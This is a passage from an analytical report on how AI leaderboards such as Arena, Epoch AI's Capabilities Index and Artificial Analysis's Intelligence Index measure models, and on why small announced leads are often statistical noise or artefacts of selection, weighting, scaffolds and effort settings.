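Leaderboards are updated often, and each update is another chance for a false claim. If a board made 20 independent comparisons between equally good models, each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false claim would be 64%. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes declaring one model better than another only when the accumulated evidence passes a stricter threshold. This limits the chance of even one false claim, however many times the board is updated. The guarantee covers average performance on a fixed benchmark, so it accounts for noise between runs but not for the choice of tasks.

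Some candidates never appear on the leaderboard. Before one release, Meta privately tested 27 versions of Llama 4 on a public ranking site and released the best, according to work that Yang and Chen cite. The released version's score benefits from selection that outsiders cannot see. Yang and Chen do not know how many versions a developer tried, so they calculate how many it could have tried before its lead stopped being significant.

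With a Bonferroni correction, the first-ranked model's lead on the old Open LLM Leaderboard remains significant if its developer tried no more than 11 versions. Versions of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so trying many of them produces fewer lucky scores than trying unrelated models. Accounting for this raises the limit to between 13 and 17, depending on how similar the versions are. If the developer had tried 27, as Meta did elsewhere, the lead would no longer be significant unless the versions were unusually alike. There is no evidence that the developer tried that many, and the leaderboard did not collect the information needed to check.

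### What an honest entry would show

Some rankings already publish much of what a reader needs. The *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (2026), which reports on a competition to detect false statements by AI models that interpret images, gives each entry a 95% interval for its score, another for its rank, and the probability that it would beat the entry below. For the top English-language entries, these probabilities were between 0.32 and 0.45, so their order is quite uncertain.

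An honest entry for one of SWE-bench Verified's tied leaders might read: "Claude 4.5 Opus at medium effort in the live-SWE scaffold scored 79.2% on 500 tasks, or 78.3% after correction for selection. Its rank is between 1 and 6 (80% interval), and it is one of 13 entries in the leading tier." The entry should also include the number of runs and whether the intervals account for new tasks, new repositories or only new runs of the same tasks.

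The board should also state how small a gap must be to count as negligible. Neuhof and Benjamini use two percentage points on MMLU in one of their examples.

Larger tests would help, but the number of tasks needed rises quickly. Xu and colleagues estimate that reducing the winner's expected overstatement on SWE-bench Verified to half a point would take about 2,500 tasks, and reducing it to a tenth of a point would take about 63,000.

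To deal with hidden candidates, Yang and Chen suggest that boards ask developers to declare how many versions they considered and to provide a record showing that they fixed the list of versions before seeing any benchmark results. But a declared number is hard to verify. It is more reliable to let the developer choose its best version however it likes, then test that version on new tasks that played no part in the choice.

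## Ratings built from head-to-head votes

Unlike a benchmark, Arena has no fixed set of tasks and no answer key. By 22 November 2026, its text board had 9.2 million votes on 427 models, according to Arena (2026). The newest models matter most for a claim of leadership, but they usually have few of those votes.

### From a vote to a rating

Arena sends a user's prompt to two models and shows the answers without the models' names. The user picks the better answer or declares a tie, and then sees the names. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, called the site the "go-to place for vibes-based evaluation" of language models.

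Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that gives each AI model a single strength, *s*. The probability that Model J beats Model K depends only on the difference between their strengths:

*P*(J beats K) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*s*(K) − *s*(J)))

A program then searches for the set of strengths that makes the votes users actually cast most probable. To put the results on a scale like the Elo ratings of chess, Arena multiplies each strength by 400/ln 10, or about 174, and adds a constant. With ratings *R*, the formula becomes:

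*P*(J beats K) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*(K) − *R*(J))/400))

The constant cancels out, so a rating of 1,526 means nothing by itself. A 10-point lead predicts that the higher-rated model wins 51.4% of the time, a 100-point lead 64%, and a 400-point lead 91%. A tie counts as half a win for each model.

The method can compare models that users have never compared directly. If J beats K 60% of the time and K beats L 60% of the time, each gap is about 70.4 points. J is then about 141 points above L, and the formula predicts that J would beat L 69% of the time. This works only if a single number can describe each model. If users preferred J to K, K to L and L to J, perhaps because each model suits different prompts, no set of ratings could reproduce their votes.

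Some models also appear in many more battles than others. LMArena, as the site then called itself, published its ranking code as a package named Arena-Rank, which reweights the data to treat models with fewer battles fairly. Users tend to favour long answers with headings, lists and bold text, so the package also adds a term to the Bradley-Terry formula for the difference in style between the two answers. It can separate a model's strength from its style because the same model writes longer answers in some battles than in others. Suppose J wins 56% of its votes against K, always with longer answers, and the extra length alone would win 54% of votes between equal models. A 56% win rate corresponds to a lead of 42 points, and length accounts for 28 of them, so J's adjusted lead is 14 points, or a 52% win rate.

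Arena has since used the same technique on two other biases, adding a term to the formula for each. In March 2026 it began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into battles, and in May it started counting those votes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left, and that a model had an advantage if its own company's model had written the earlier part of the conversation. The new battles also brought longer and harder prompts and more coding. The overall rating is an average over whatever users ask, so a change in the prompts can move it even if no model has changed.

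### Intervals and rank spreads

Beside each rating, Arena publishes a 95% confidence interval and a rank spread, which is its version of a rank interval. Arena defines the ends of the spread for a model M as follows:

- best rank = 1 + the number of models whose lower limit is above M's upper limit
- worst rank = 1 + the number of other models whose upper limit is above M's lower limit

The best rank assumes that M's true rating is at the top of its interval and every other model's is at the bottom. The worst rank assumes the reverse. Arena had these ratings on its text board in mid-November 2026:

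| Position | Model | Rating | Rank spread | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 1,526 ± 10 | 1–3 | 4,273 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 1,522 ± 5 | 1–3 | 20,779 |
| 3 | Muse Wonder (Meta) | 1,511 ± 6 | 1–8 | 12,696 |
| 4 | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 1,507 ± 6 | 3–10 | 15,793 |
| 23 | OpenAI's highest entry | 1,485 ± 4 | 13–34 | 43,925 |

Opus 5.5's interval runs from 1,501 to 1,513. Both Google models have lower limits above 1,513, so Opus 5.5's best possible rank is third. Carbon's lower limit is 1,516, and only Argon and Muse Wonder have upper limits above that, so Carbon's worst possible rank is also third.

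With a four-point lead, Carbon would be expected to win 50.6% of its battles against Argon. If the errors in the two ratings are independent, the 95% interval for the lead runs from about −7 to +15 points, so the votes do not show which model is better. Arena would need about 59,000 votes from direct battles between the two, with no ties, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true four-point gap from those battles alone. Carbon had 4,273 votes in total from its battles with all opponents.

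Google's Carbon leads Anthropic's Opus 5.5 by 19 points, with an interval from about 7 to 31, so the lead is statistically clear. The difference is small in practice, because Opus 5.5 would still win about 47% of their battles, and 45.5% even if the gap were 31 points. These figures depend a little on how Arena handles ties. Arena also publishes a board that leaves out ties, which spreads the ratings further apart, and the gap there was 24 points.

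Muse Wonder's case is less clear. Its rank spread starts at 1 because its upper limit and Argon's lower limit are both about 1,517. An ordinary test of the 11-point gap between the two models would give an interval of roughly 3 to 19 points, so Argon's lead would be statistically significant. Arena's no-overlap rule is stricter, which is reasonable when a reader picks the top few of more than 400 models after seeing the results.

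Arena also says that two models are tied if their rank spreads overlap, which is too loose. Carbon and Opus 5.5 could each be third, so this definition makes them tied even though their confidence intervals do not overlap. The confidence intervals are a better guide to whether one model is ahead of another.

Sometimes one model is clearly first. On 16 January 2026, LMArena's *Text Arena* (2026) listed a Google model at 1,490 ± 5 points, with a rank spread of 1 to 1, and xAI's best model at 1,477 ± 5. Google's lead was statistically significant, but a 13-point lead corresponds to a predicted win rate of only about 52% against xAI's model.

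With ratings this close, a few votes can decide first place. If two models four points apart met 2,000 times without ties, the expected result would be about 1,012 wins to 988, and 13 voters choosing the other answer would reverse it. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* that removing a tiny share of an arena's votes could change which model came first. A small number of careless or dishonest voters could therefore matter. Because the researchers looked for the most influential votes, their finding does not show that losing a few votes at random would usually change the leader.

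### How the leader changes

Arena also rates models separately on different kinds of prompt. On 22 November 2026, three different models led these four boards:

| Board | Votes | First | Second | Gap | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All text prompts | 9.2 million | Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 4 Argon | 7 | 8th |
| Creative writing | 1.5 million | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 4 | 1st |
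| Mathematics | 0.7 million | Gemini 4 Argon | Claude Fable 5.1 | 7 | 10th |
| Software and IT services | 3.1 million | Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 4 Argon | 1 | below 15th |

Anthropic could therefore have claimed first place in creative writing, and Google could have claimed it in mathematics and software. None of these leads is convincing. The creative-writing board has about a sixth as many votes as the full board, so a typical interval is about two and a half times as wide. Argon's ±5 would become about ±12, three times the size of Fable 5.2's lead. The one-point software lead would be too small to distinguish from a tie even with all 9.2 million votes.

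Larger differences between boards are more informative. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 was 25 points behind Carbon on the board for all prompts but 7 points ahead on the board for creative writing. Part of that 32-point swing may be noise, but it is large enough to suggest that Fable is relatively better at creative writing than at the average request.

The uncertainty is worse on narrower boards. In early November, nine models on Arena's board for hard prompts in English had rank spreads that started at 1, so any of them could have been the best, and no single company had a clear claim to first place. One of the nine, a Xiaomi model in 15th place, had only 927 votes and a spread from 1 to 62.

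Adjusting for style can also reverse the order of two models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, both older models, had almost the same votes in late October as in mid-November, so Arena's unadjusted October board can be fairly compared with its adjusted November one for these two. The Google model led by 39 points without the adjustment (1,458 to 1,419) but trailed by five with it (1,445 to 1,450). The adjustment also helps OpenAI. The OpenAI model that ranked highest in mid-November trailed Gemini 4 Argon by 69 points on the unadjusted October board and by 37 with the adjustment. Google held first place on both boards, though Carbon had not yet joined the October one.

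The unadjusted ratings are more useful to a company that wants to know which answers its customers will like, since customers will see the formatting too. The adjusted ratings are better for comparing the content of the answers, but they can overcorrect. A longer answer sometimes wins because it includes a necessary step that the shorter one left out, and the adjustment may then remove some of the credit it deserves.

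### What a vote for everyday chat shows about capability

The question at the top of Arena's text leaderboard is "Which model is the best at everyday chat?" The model ranked first is not necessarily the best at difficult work.

Mathematics is the clearest example. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record on the mathematics part of Epoch AI's index, but its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, ranked 14th on Arena's mathematics board, 33 points behind Argon. A likely reason is that most users ask questions every leading model can answer correctly, so they vote for the explanation that is clearer or more pleasant to read. When a question is hard enough to separate the models, many users cannot tell which answer is right.

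New models also gain less on Arena than on tests of difficult work. Claude Fable 5.2 was first on Artificial Analysis's index in November, but on Arena's text board it was one point behind Claude Opus 4.6, a much older Anthropic model. In mid-November the model in 100th place was 87 points below Carbon, so the formula predicts that it would win about 38% of their battles. That does not mean it could do 38% of the difficult tasks Carbon can do, because for many everyday requests both models' answers are good enough.

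Votes measure capability better when users can try out the result. On the web-development board, users compare websites they can interact with, and a page with a broken button is likely to lose. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* describes the relevant skill as making an appealing application that works as the user intended. Appearance still affects votes, and a user who tries a website for a minute may miss a security flaw.

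In June 2026 Arena launched a separate board for agents that does not rely on preference votes alone. It also uses signals from real sessions, such as whether users downloaded the files an agent made or had to ask it to try again. The results depend heavily on how Arena defines these measures. Its original steerability score, for example, counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it, so making more mistakes gave a model more chances to earn credit, and a model that got everything right the first time earned none. Arena changed that score in September and made a similar change to its score for command-line reliability in October. The October change moved many models on the board, although the models had not changed.

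### The Llama 4 episode

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download, and advertised an Arena score of 1,417, the second highest. The score came from an "experimental chat version" that Meta had not released. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised to appeal to human voters. Arena later added the released version, which ranked 32nd.

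More votes would not have corrected this error. The score may have been accurate for the experimental version, but that was a different model from the one released. By mid-November 2026, the released Maverick was 254th with 1,327 ± 4 points. This score is not directly comparable with 1,417, because Arena has changed its methods and mix of models since the earlier score.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in a podcast interview a few weeks after the release that the company was "going to index primarily on the products", meaning that it would judge its models mainly by how they performed in its own products. Willison quoted the remark on his blog.

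### *The Leaderboard Illusion* and Arena's reply

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), which argued that Arena's rules favoured a few large companies. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site. They found that some companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best result. In their most extreme example, Meta tested 27 private versions of Llama 4. Willison wrote that he had known about preview testing but that its scale surprised him.

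The second complaint was that Arena showed proprietary models to users more often than open ones and removed fewer of them, which gave the developers of proprietary models more prompts and votes. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models had received 29.7% between them. A developer can use this data to train its next model to give answers that Arena's voters like. In one of the paper's experiments, training on Arena data improved a model's results by up to 112%.

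Arena disputed much of this. Its strongest objection was to the claim that private testing could raise a score by 100 points or more. That figure came from a simulation, and its size depended on how much Singh and colleagues chose to make the simulated versions differ. Arena estimated that the effect was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it shrank towards zero as new votes came in.

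A rough calculation supports Arena on the size of the effect. Models on its board with about 2,200 votes have intervals of around ±12 points. If a company tested 27 equally good versions with intervals that wide, the highest score would be about 12 points too high on average. New votes would dilute this error to about six points by the time the winner had doubled its votes. But Arena was wrong to call an effect of this size minimal in a contest for first place. Eleven points is nearly three times the gap between first and second place in mid-November 2026 and equals the gap between second and third.

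If the private versions really differ, the company also gains by choosing the one that voters like best. Arena considers this a benefit because it helps developers find their best models. That defence is fair if the company releases the version it chose and claims only that users prefer it, but it does not support a claim that the model is more capable in general.

Singh and colleagues also submitted identical copies of a model and received different scores. Arena replied that the scores, 1,069 and 1,054, had overlapping confidence intervals and differed only by chance. This is correct, but a developer that published only the higher score would have gained 15 points without improving its model.

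In response to complaints of unequal treatment, Arena said that any developer could test as many versions as it liked, within the site's capacity, and that this policy had been public since March 2024. In early 2025 it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. These facts answer the charge that the policy was secret, but a company that can afford to build 27 versions still has an advantage. Because Arena published results only for publicly available models, the unsuccessful versions stayed hidden.

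Arena's answer on data was weaker. It said that Singh and colleagues had left out open-weight models such as Llama, and that open models made up 40.9% of the models on its board rather than the reported 8.8%. But that figure doesn't show what share of the votes open models received, and Arena confirmed that it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience. It also pointed out that the 112% improvement was on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge, rather than on human votes. The gain on the real site could therefore be much smaller, although Arena did not show that it was zero.

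### Changes to the rules

Arena replied that it planned to state explicitly that every developer may test several versions, to mark models it had retired from battles, and to label some new scores "provisional". Until then, it had published a model's score after 2,000 votes, including votes from before the model's release. Under the plan, if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, the score would remain provisional until the released model had collected another 2,000 votes.

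If a developer tested ten equally good versions, each with an interval of ±12 points, the threshold of ten would leave the best score unlabelled, even though it would be about nine points too high on average. The extra 2,000 votes would also only halve that error for a model that had begun with 2,000. A stricter rule would rate the public version only on votes cast after its release. This would also prevent a repeat of the Llama 4 episode, provided that Arena checked that the version in its battles was the one the public could use.

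## Indices that combine many benchmarks

Arena's votes measure which answers people like, and a single benchmark covers only a narrow range of skills and difficulty. Judging who is ahead overall requires combining many tests into one number. Epoch AI does this by fitting a statistical model, while Artificial Analysis takes a weighted average.

### How the ECI puts models and benchmarks on one scale

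A plain average is misleading when models have taken different tests, because 60% on a hard test may be a better result than 90% on an easy one. The ECI avoids this by estimating how hard each benchmark is at the same time as how capable each model is. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which resembles the item response theory that examiners use. It predicts the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* as

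score(*m*, *b*) = σ(*α*(*b*) × (*C*(*m*) − *D*(*b*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)) is the same S-shaped curve that converts a rating gap into a win rate on Arena. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope, *α*, is how quickly scores rise as models improve, and it is high when the benchmark's tasks are similarly hard.

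For a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, the formula predicts a score of 50% for a model at 150 on the index, 73% for one at 160 and 95% for one at 180.

A program searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimize the sum of squared differences between the predicted and actual scores. Two models can be compared even if they share no benchmarks, as long as other models' scores connect the benchmarks they were tested on. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers 19% of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results before it scores a model.

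The fit leaves the scale's zero point and unit arbitrary. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the predictions, and neither does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A score of 161 is therefore meaningful only relative to other scores, and readers can compare any gap with the 20 points between those two models.

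Epoch AI also has to decide what counts as one model. An early version of the index scored each effort setting separately. It put GPT-5 at 150.00 on medium effort and 149.63 on high, although high effort did better on both tests for which Epoch AI listed results. The index now gives each model one score, using its best result on each benchmark across all settings. This is fairer to models with expensive settings, but a model that testers have run more often has had more chances of a lucky best result.

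### Why two intervals cannot settle a comparison

Epoch AI long calculated its intervals with a bootstrap. A program drew random resamples of the benchmark scores, refitted the whole index to each one, and took the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of a model's results as its 90% interval. The table compares scores that Epoch AI published in mid-2026 with its data from 1 September:

| Model | Mid-2026 | September 2026 |
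|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.29 (158.43–170.30) | 161.71 (158.95–164.88) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 161.00 (158.16–169.22) | 162.48 (159.33–165.76) |
| GPT-5 (anchor) | 150.00 (147.33–156.34) | 150.00 (no interval) |

In mid-2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro led Anthropic's Fable 5 by 0.29 points, but the interval around each model's score was more than 11 points wide. Both intervals were also lopsided, with GPT-5.5 Pro's reaching 9.0 points above its score but only 2.9 below.

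Part of the reason is that the S-shaped curve flattens near the top. If the invented benchmark has 200 tasks, a score of 50% has a 95% interval of about ±7 percentage points, which corresponds to capabilities between 147 and 153. A score of 95% has a narrower interval of ±3 percentage points, but that corresponds to capabilities between 174 and 189, around an estimate of 179. Near-perfect scores can therefore rule out a weak model but provide little information about how strong a strong one is. *A benchmark is a sensor*, an essay on the index, illustrates this with a simplified model in which a middling score on a hard test gives an estimate of 161.6 ± 0.75 and a score of 95% gives 176 ± 4. The simplified model assumes equal noise at every score, which probably exaggerates the noise near the top.

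Flat curves cannot fully explain the lopsided intervals, because GPT-5 had one too, even though its score is fixed at 150 by definition. The mid-2026 intervals must therefore have included uncertainty about the scale itself. The upper margins also grew with the scores, from 4.0 points for GPT-4o at 129 to 6.3 for GPT-5 and 9.0 for GPT-5.5 Pro, as they would if some resamples stretched the whole scale upward.

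Ho and colleagues describe a likely source of such stretching. Few models have done well on the newest and hardest benchmarks, so the fit tends to overestimate how difficult they are. An error in a benchmark's estimated difficulty shifts the score of every model that took it. By September the anchors had no intervals, and the upper margins of the two leading models had shrunk to about three points. Epoch AI had more data by then, but most of the earlier lopsidedness probably came from uncertainty shared by all the top models.

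Errors that two models share cancel out when the models are compared. Suppose one resample puts two models at 170 and 169, and another puts them at 160 and 159. Each model's interval is wide, but the first model is one point ahead both times. The variance of the gap between two scores is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance, which measures how much the two errors move together. Separate intervals leave out the covariance, so they can't show how uncertain the gap is.

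In the September figures, Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.77 points, and the published intervals imply standard errors of about 2.0 points for Fable 5 and 1.8 for GPT-5.5 Pro. The probability that Fable 5 was really ahead would be about 61% if the errors were independent and about 82% if their correlation were 0.9. The published intervals are compatible with either correlation, and neither probability is high enough for a confident claim.

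In June 2026 the news site ProPakistani reported that Fable 5 had beaten GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 to 160 on Epoch AI's index, putting Anthropic in the lead for the first time in over a year. Epoch AI's mid-2026 table had GPT-5.5 Pro ahead, and its September data had Fable 5 ahead. The order can change even when the models don't, because Epoch AI refits every score when it adds results. Epoch AI says refitting rarely changes the rankings much. That may be true of the full list, but the top two scores were close enough for small shifts to swap them.

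In November Epoch AI changed to a Bayesian method that accounts for shared errors and gives the probability that one model is more capable than another. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a 99% probability that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, and a 72% probability that it is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, which leaves a 28% chance that Opus 5.5 is the better model. These probabilities are much more useful for judging a lead than two separate intervals, but they still depend on the benchmarks in the index and assume that one number can describe a model.

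### How long leads last

Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on its release on 9 November 2026, five points above the previous record, held by GPT-6 Astra. If its score was about as uncertain as Fable 5's had been in September, a five-point lead would have about a 97% chance of being real even if the errors in the two models' scores were independent, and a higher chance if they shared errors. This lead was much better supported than Anthropic's one-point lead in June.

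It was also unusually large. The record had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, appeared. From that trend, Epoch AI predicted that a new leader in mid-November would score about 168, with a 90% interval from 164.5 to 174. Fable 5.2 scored at the top of that range. Bogaart and colleagues note that this is only one data point, so it does not establish that progress has sped up.

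But the lead was short. Hong reported that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2 later in November. Even a large, statistically convincing gap can close so soon that a rival has little time to feel its effects.

Most leads on the ECI have been short. Epoch AI counted the days between each record-holder's release and the release of the model that beat it:

| Model | Reached the top | Days at the top |
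|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 352 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 98 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 96 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 84 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 61 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 58 |

Seventeen models took the lead after GPT-4 between February 2024 and June 2026, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks. The count treats any increase in the top score as a change of leader, and Epoch AI says several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes. It is doubtful even that Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's long lead, because Opus was only 0.3 points ahead in the September data and both models had intervals more than six points wide.

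Companies also hold first place for longer than their models do, because the model that takes the lead often comes from the company that already had it. GPT-5's 61 days in first place ended when OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro. On the September scores, OpenAI led from April to November 2025 with four successive models. Seven weeks is therefore a fair estimate of how long a model stays in first place, but it understates how long a rival company may spend behind.

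### What a lead means in hours of work

The evaluation group METR uses a more concrete scale, the time horizon. This is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes people. According to Epoch AI, a five-point gain on the ECI corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon when the index launched. If this still holds, Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-6 Astra meant that Fable could handle tasks about twice as long.

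Capability scores track the time horizon fairly closely but not exactly. Ho and colleagues found that they explained about 85% of the variation in its logarithm. Scores on individual benchmarks explained a median of 62%, across the 18 with enough data.

Converting ECI scores to time horizons makes the same uncertainty look larger, because each ECI point multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. Fable 5's September interval of about three points either way means multiplying or dividing its time horizon by roughly 1.6. An estimate of ten hours would range from about 6.5 to 16, before allowing for any error in the conversion. The conversion also makes small leads sound impressive, since a three-point lead, which might be mostly noise, can be reported as the ability to do tasks 50% longer.

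Forecasts are even more uncertain. Ho and colleagues extended the trend to October 2028 and predicted a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

### Artificial Analysis's weighted average

Artificial Analysis chooses its weights by hand. For the fifth version of its Intelligence Index, in October 2026, Artificial Analysis gave each of four fields a quarter of the total:

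| Field | Benchmarks and weights |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 15%, Terminal-Bench 4.0 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt v2 (hard questions) 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

A weighted average of benchmark scores is easier to understand than the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and anyone who disagrees with the weights can recalculate the result. But it requires every model to take every test.

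Some of the tests are very small. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 tasks, and the hard part of CritPt, a physics test, has 40 questions. For a model that solves about half of each in a single run, the standard errors are 6.0 and 7.9 percentage points. When weighted and combined, these errors alone give the index a standard error of about 1.2 points, or a 95% margin of ±2.3. Wang's rule is that the error in a paired gap is about the same as the error in one score, so the margin for a gap between two frontier models would be similar. The other seven benchmarks widen the margin further.

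Claude Opus 5.5's 58-to-57 lead over GPT-6 Astra in October was well inside that margin. So was GPT-6.2 Astra's lead of about two points over Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in November. GPT-6.2 Astra's five-point improvement over GPT-6 Astra is more convincing.

### How new weights reorder close models

Changing an index's weights can change which model leads. Suppose an index covers four fields, and Model A leads Model B by seven points in coding, trails by three in science and is level in the other two. With equal weights, A leads by one point overall. If coding counted for 15% and science for 35%, the two would tie, and any further shift of weight from coding to science would put B ahead.

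This seems to have happened in September 2026. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on the Intelligence Index, five points below Fable 5.1 (Artificial Analysis, *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). The next day, Artificial Analysis (2026) released an interim version of the index that added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf, dropped GPQA Diamond because the best models were already scoring close to the maximum, and gave more weight to tests with hidden questions. By 9 September, the two models were tied.

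The new mix of tests is the most obvious explanation but may not be the only one. Artificial Analysis upgraded its grading at the same time, and the three-point gap between the two models on its separate coding-agent index also disappeared that week. Either way, a company could have announced a five-point lead on Thursday and lost it by the following Wednesday, though neither model had changed.

The fifth version widened the gap between the best model overall and the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download, or soon will be able to) from 3 points to 12. The new figure could well be more accurate, since harder tests may have revealed a difference that easier ones had hidden. But a reader who compared the two figures without knowing that the index had changed would conclude that open models had suddenly fallen far behind.

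The ECI has no hand-set weights, but its developers still choose the benchmarks, and adding several mathematics tests would help models that are good at mathematics. The fit also gives more influence to tests on which a model's score is in the steep part of the curve. On the invented benchmark, one extra point of capability raises the predicted score about five times as much when the score is 50% as when it is 95%. A benchmark therefore has less influence on the top of the ranking as the best models master it.

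New benchmark results can change a model's score by more than its lead. GPT-6 Astra had 166 points when Lee reported its two-point lead over Fable 5.1, but 169 by early November. The switch to Bayesian scoring moved models by only about one point on average, so new benchmark results probably account for much of the rise. The rise strengthened Astra's lead, but a three-point fall would have erased it.

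### What one number hides

There is a good case for a single scale, because a model that is much better at one kind of task is usually better at others. Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different fields, not far below the 0.79 between benchmarks in the same field. But these correlations come from comparing models of very different ability. They are less useful for ranking two frontier models, whose overall difference may be smaller than their differences by field.

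Ho and colleagues found such differences in their own prediction errors. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. They regard this as weak evidence that Anthropic had concentrated on code and Google on other skills.

Epoch AI now publishes separate scores for fields such as mathematics and software engineering, on the same scale as its general score. GPT-6 Astra scored 164 for software engineering, which means that it did as well on those tests as a typical model with a general score of 164. It scored 170 for mathematics. A buyer who wanted a model for programming would have learned more from the software engineering score than from the model's record general score.

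Artificial Analysis also publishes indexes for individual professions, such as law and finance, and weights skills by how often they appear in real tasks in each field. Kan and colleagues, who made the GDPx benchmark, reject that kind of approach for tracking the frontier. They argue that tests should concentrate on the fields where the best models will matter most, such as chip design and biology, and they leave out government and real estate. Both principles are reasonable, but indexes built on them could rank different models first.

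The tests inside the Intelligence Index also had different leaders in November. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Astra led on Terminal-Bench-Science, while Fable 5.2 led on CritPt, HLE-Diamond and factual knowledge. GPT-6.2 Astra also beat Fable 5.2 by 79 to 75 on a new robotics test, which has no weight in the index.

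## Errors that error bars leave out

Averaging many benchmarks reduces sampling error but does not remove distortions that affect a model's score every time. Several of these distortions are larger than the leads companies announce.

### Scaffolds and test conditions

On agent benchmarks, the scaffold determines what the model sees, which tools it has and what happens after a mistake. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2026) argues that among frontier models on long tasks, the scaffold often matters more than the model. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder programming test than SWE-bench Verified, six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in one standard scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5, the best of them, scored 55.4% in Anthropic's own scaffold, Claude Code. That 9.5-point gain is almost twice the gap between first and sixth place. On SWE-bench Verified,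 Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold shifted scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking.

Most published comparisons of scaffolds use single runs, so they mix the scaffold's effect with ordinary variation between runs. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) separated the two by running seven models in three widely used scaffolds and then repeating runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, switching scaffolds typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same setup. Switching models changed 26%. On 391 other tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 95.1% in Claude Code, 93.4% in OpenCode and 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent, but these differences were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

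Liu and Han found large effects for particular pairs of model and scaffold. OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model, probably in part because it does not continue an answer that hits the length limit. But OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with a DeepSeek model on the hard tasks. A tester therefore cannot correct for a scaffold by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points.

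The two papers can be reconciled, because Liu and Han compared three mature products, while some of the larger gaps elsewhere come from scaffolds that suit a model or a test badly. They cite one scaffold that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. Good scaffolds may usually differ by only a couple of points, but that is enough to reverse many leads at the top. Larger leads are less likely to reverse. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 kept the same order in three scaffold settings.

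Scores also depend on the test hardware and on how the model is accessed. *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports that in Anthropic's internal experiments, giving the test machines more resources changed Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores by up to 6 points. Epoch AI found that one cloud provider never received the effort setting for an open OpenAI model, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort.

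### Effort and budget

Rankings usually compare models at their highest effort settings, and a different setting can reverse the order. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested models on 544 questions that most people find easy. On the strictest measure, GPT-6.2 Astra beat Gemini 4 Neon by 92.4% to 85.8% at the highest effort. At low effort, Astra lost 18 to 20 points while Neon's score barely changed, which put Neon ahead by more than ten points. Each order is correct for its setting, so the low-effort order is the relevant one for a customer who runs everything at low effort.

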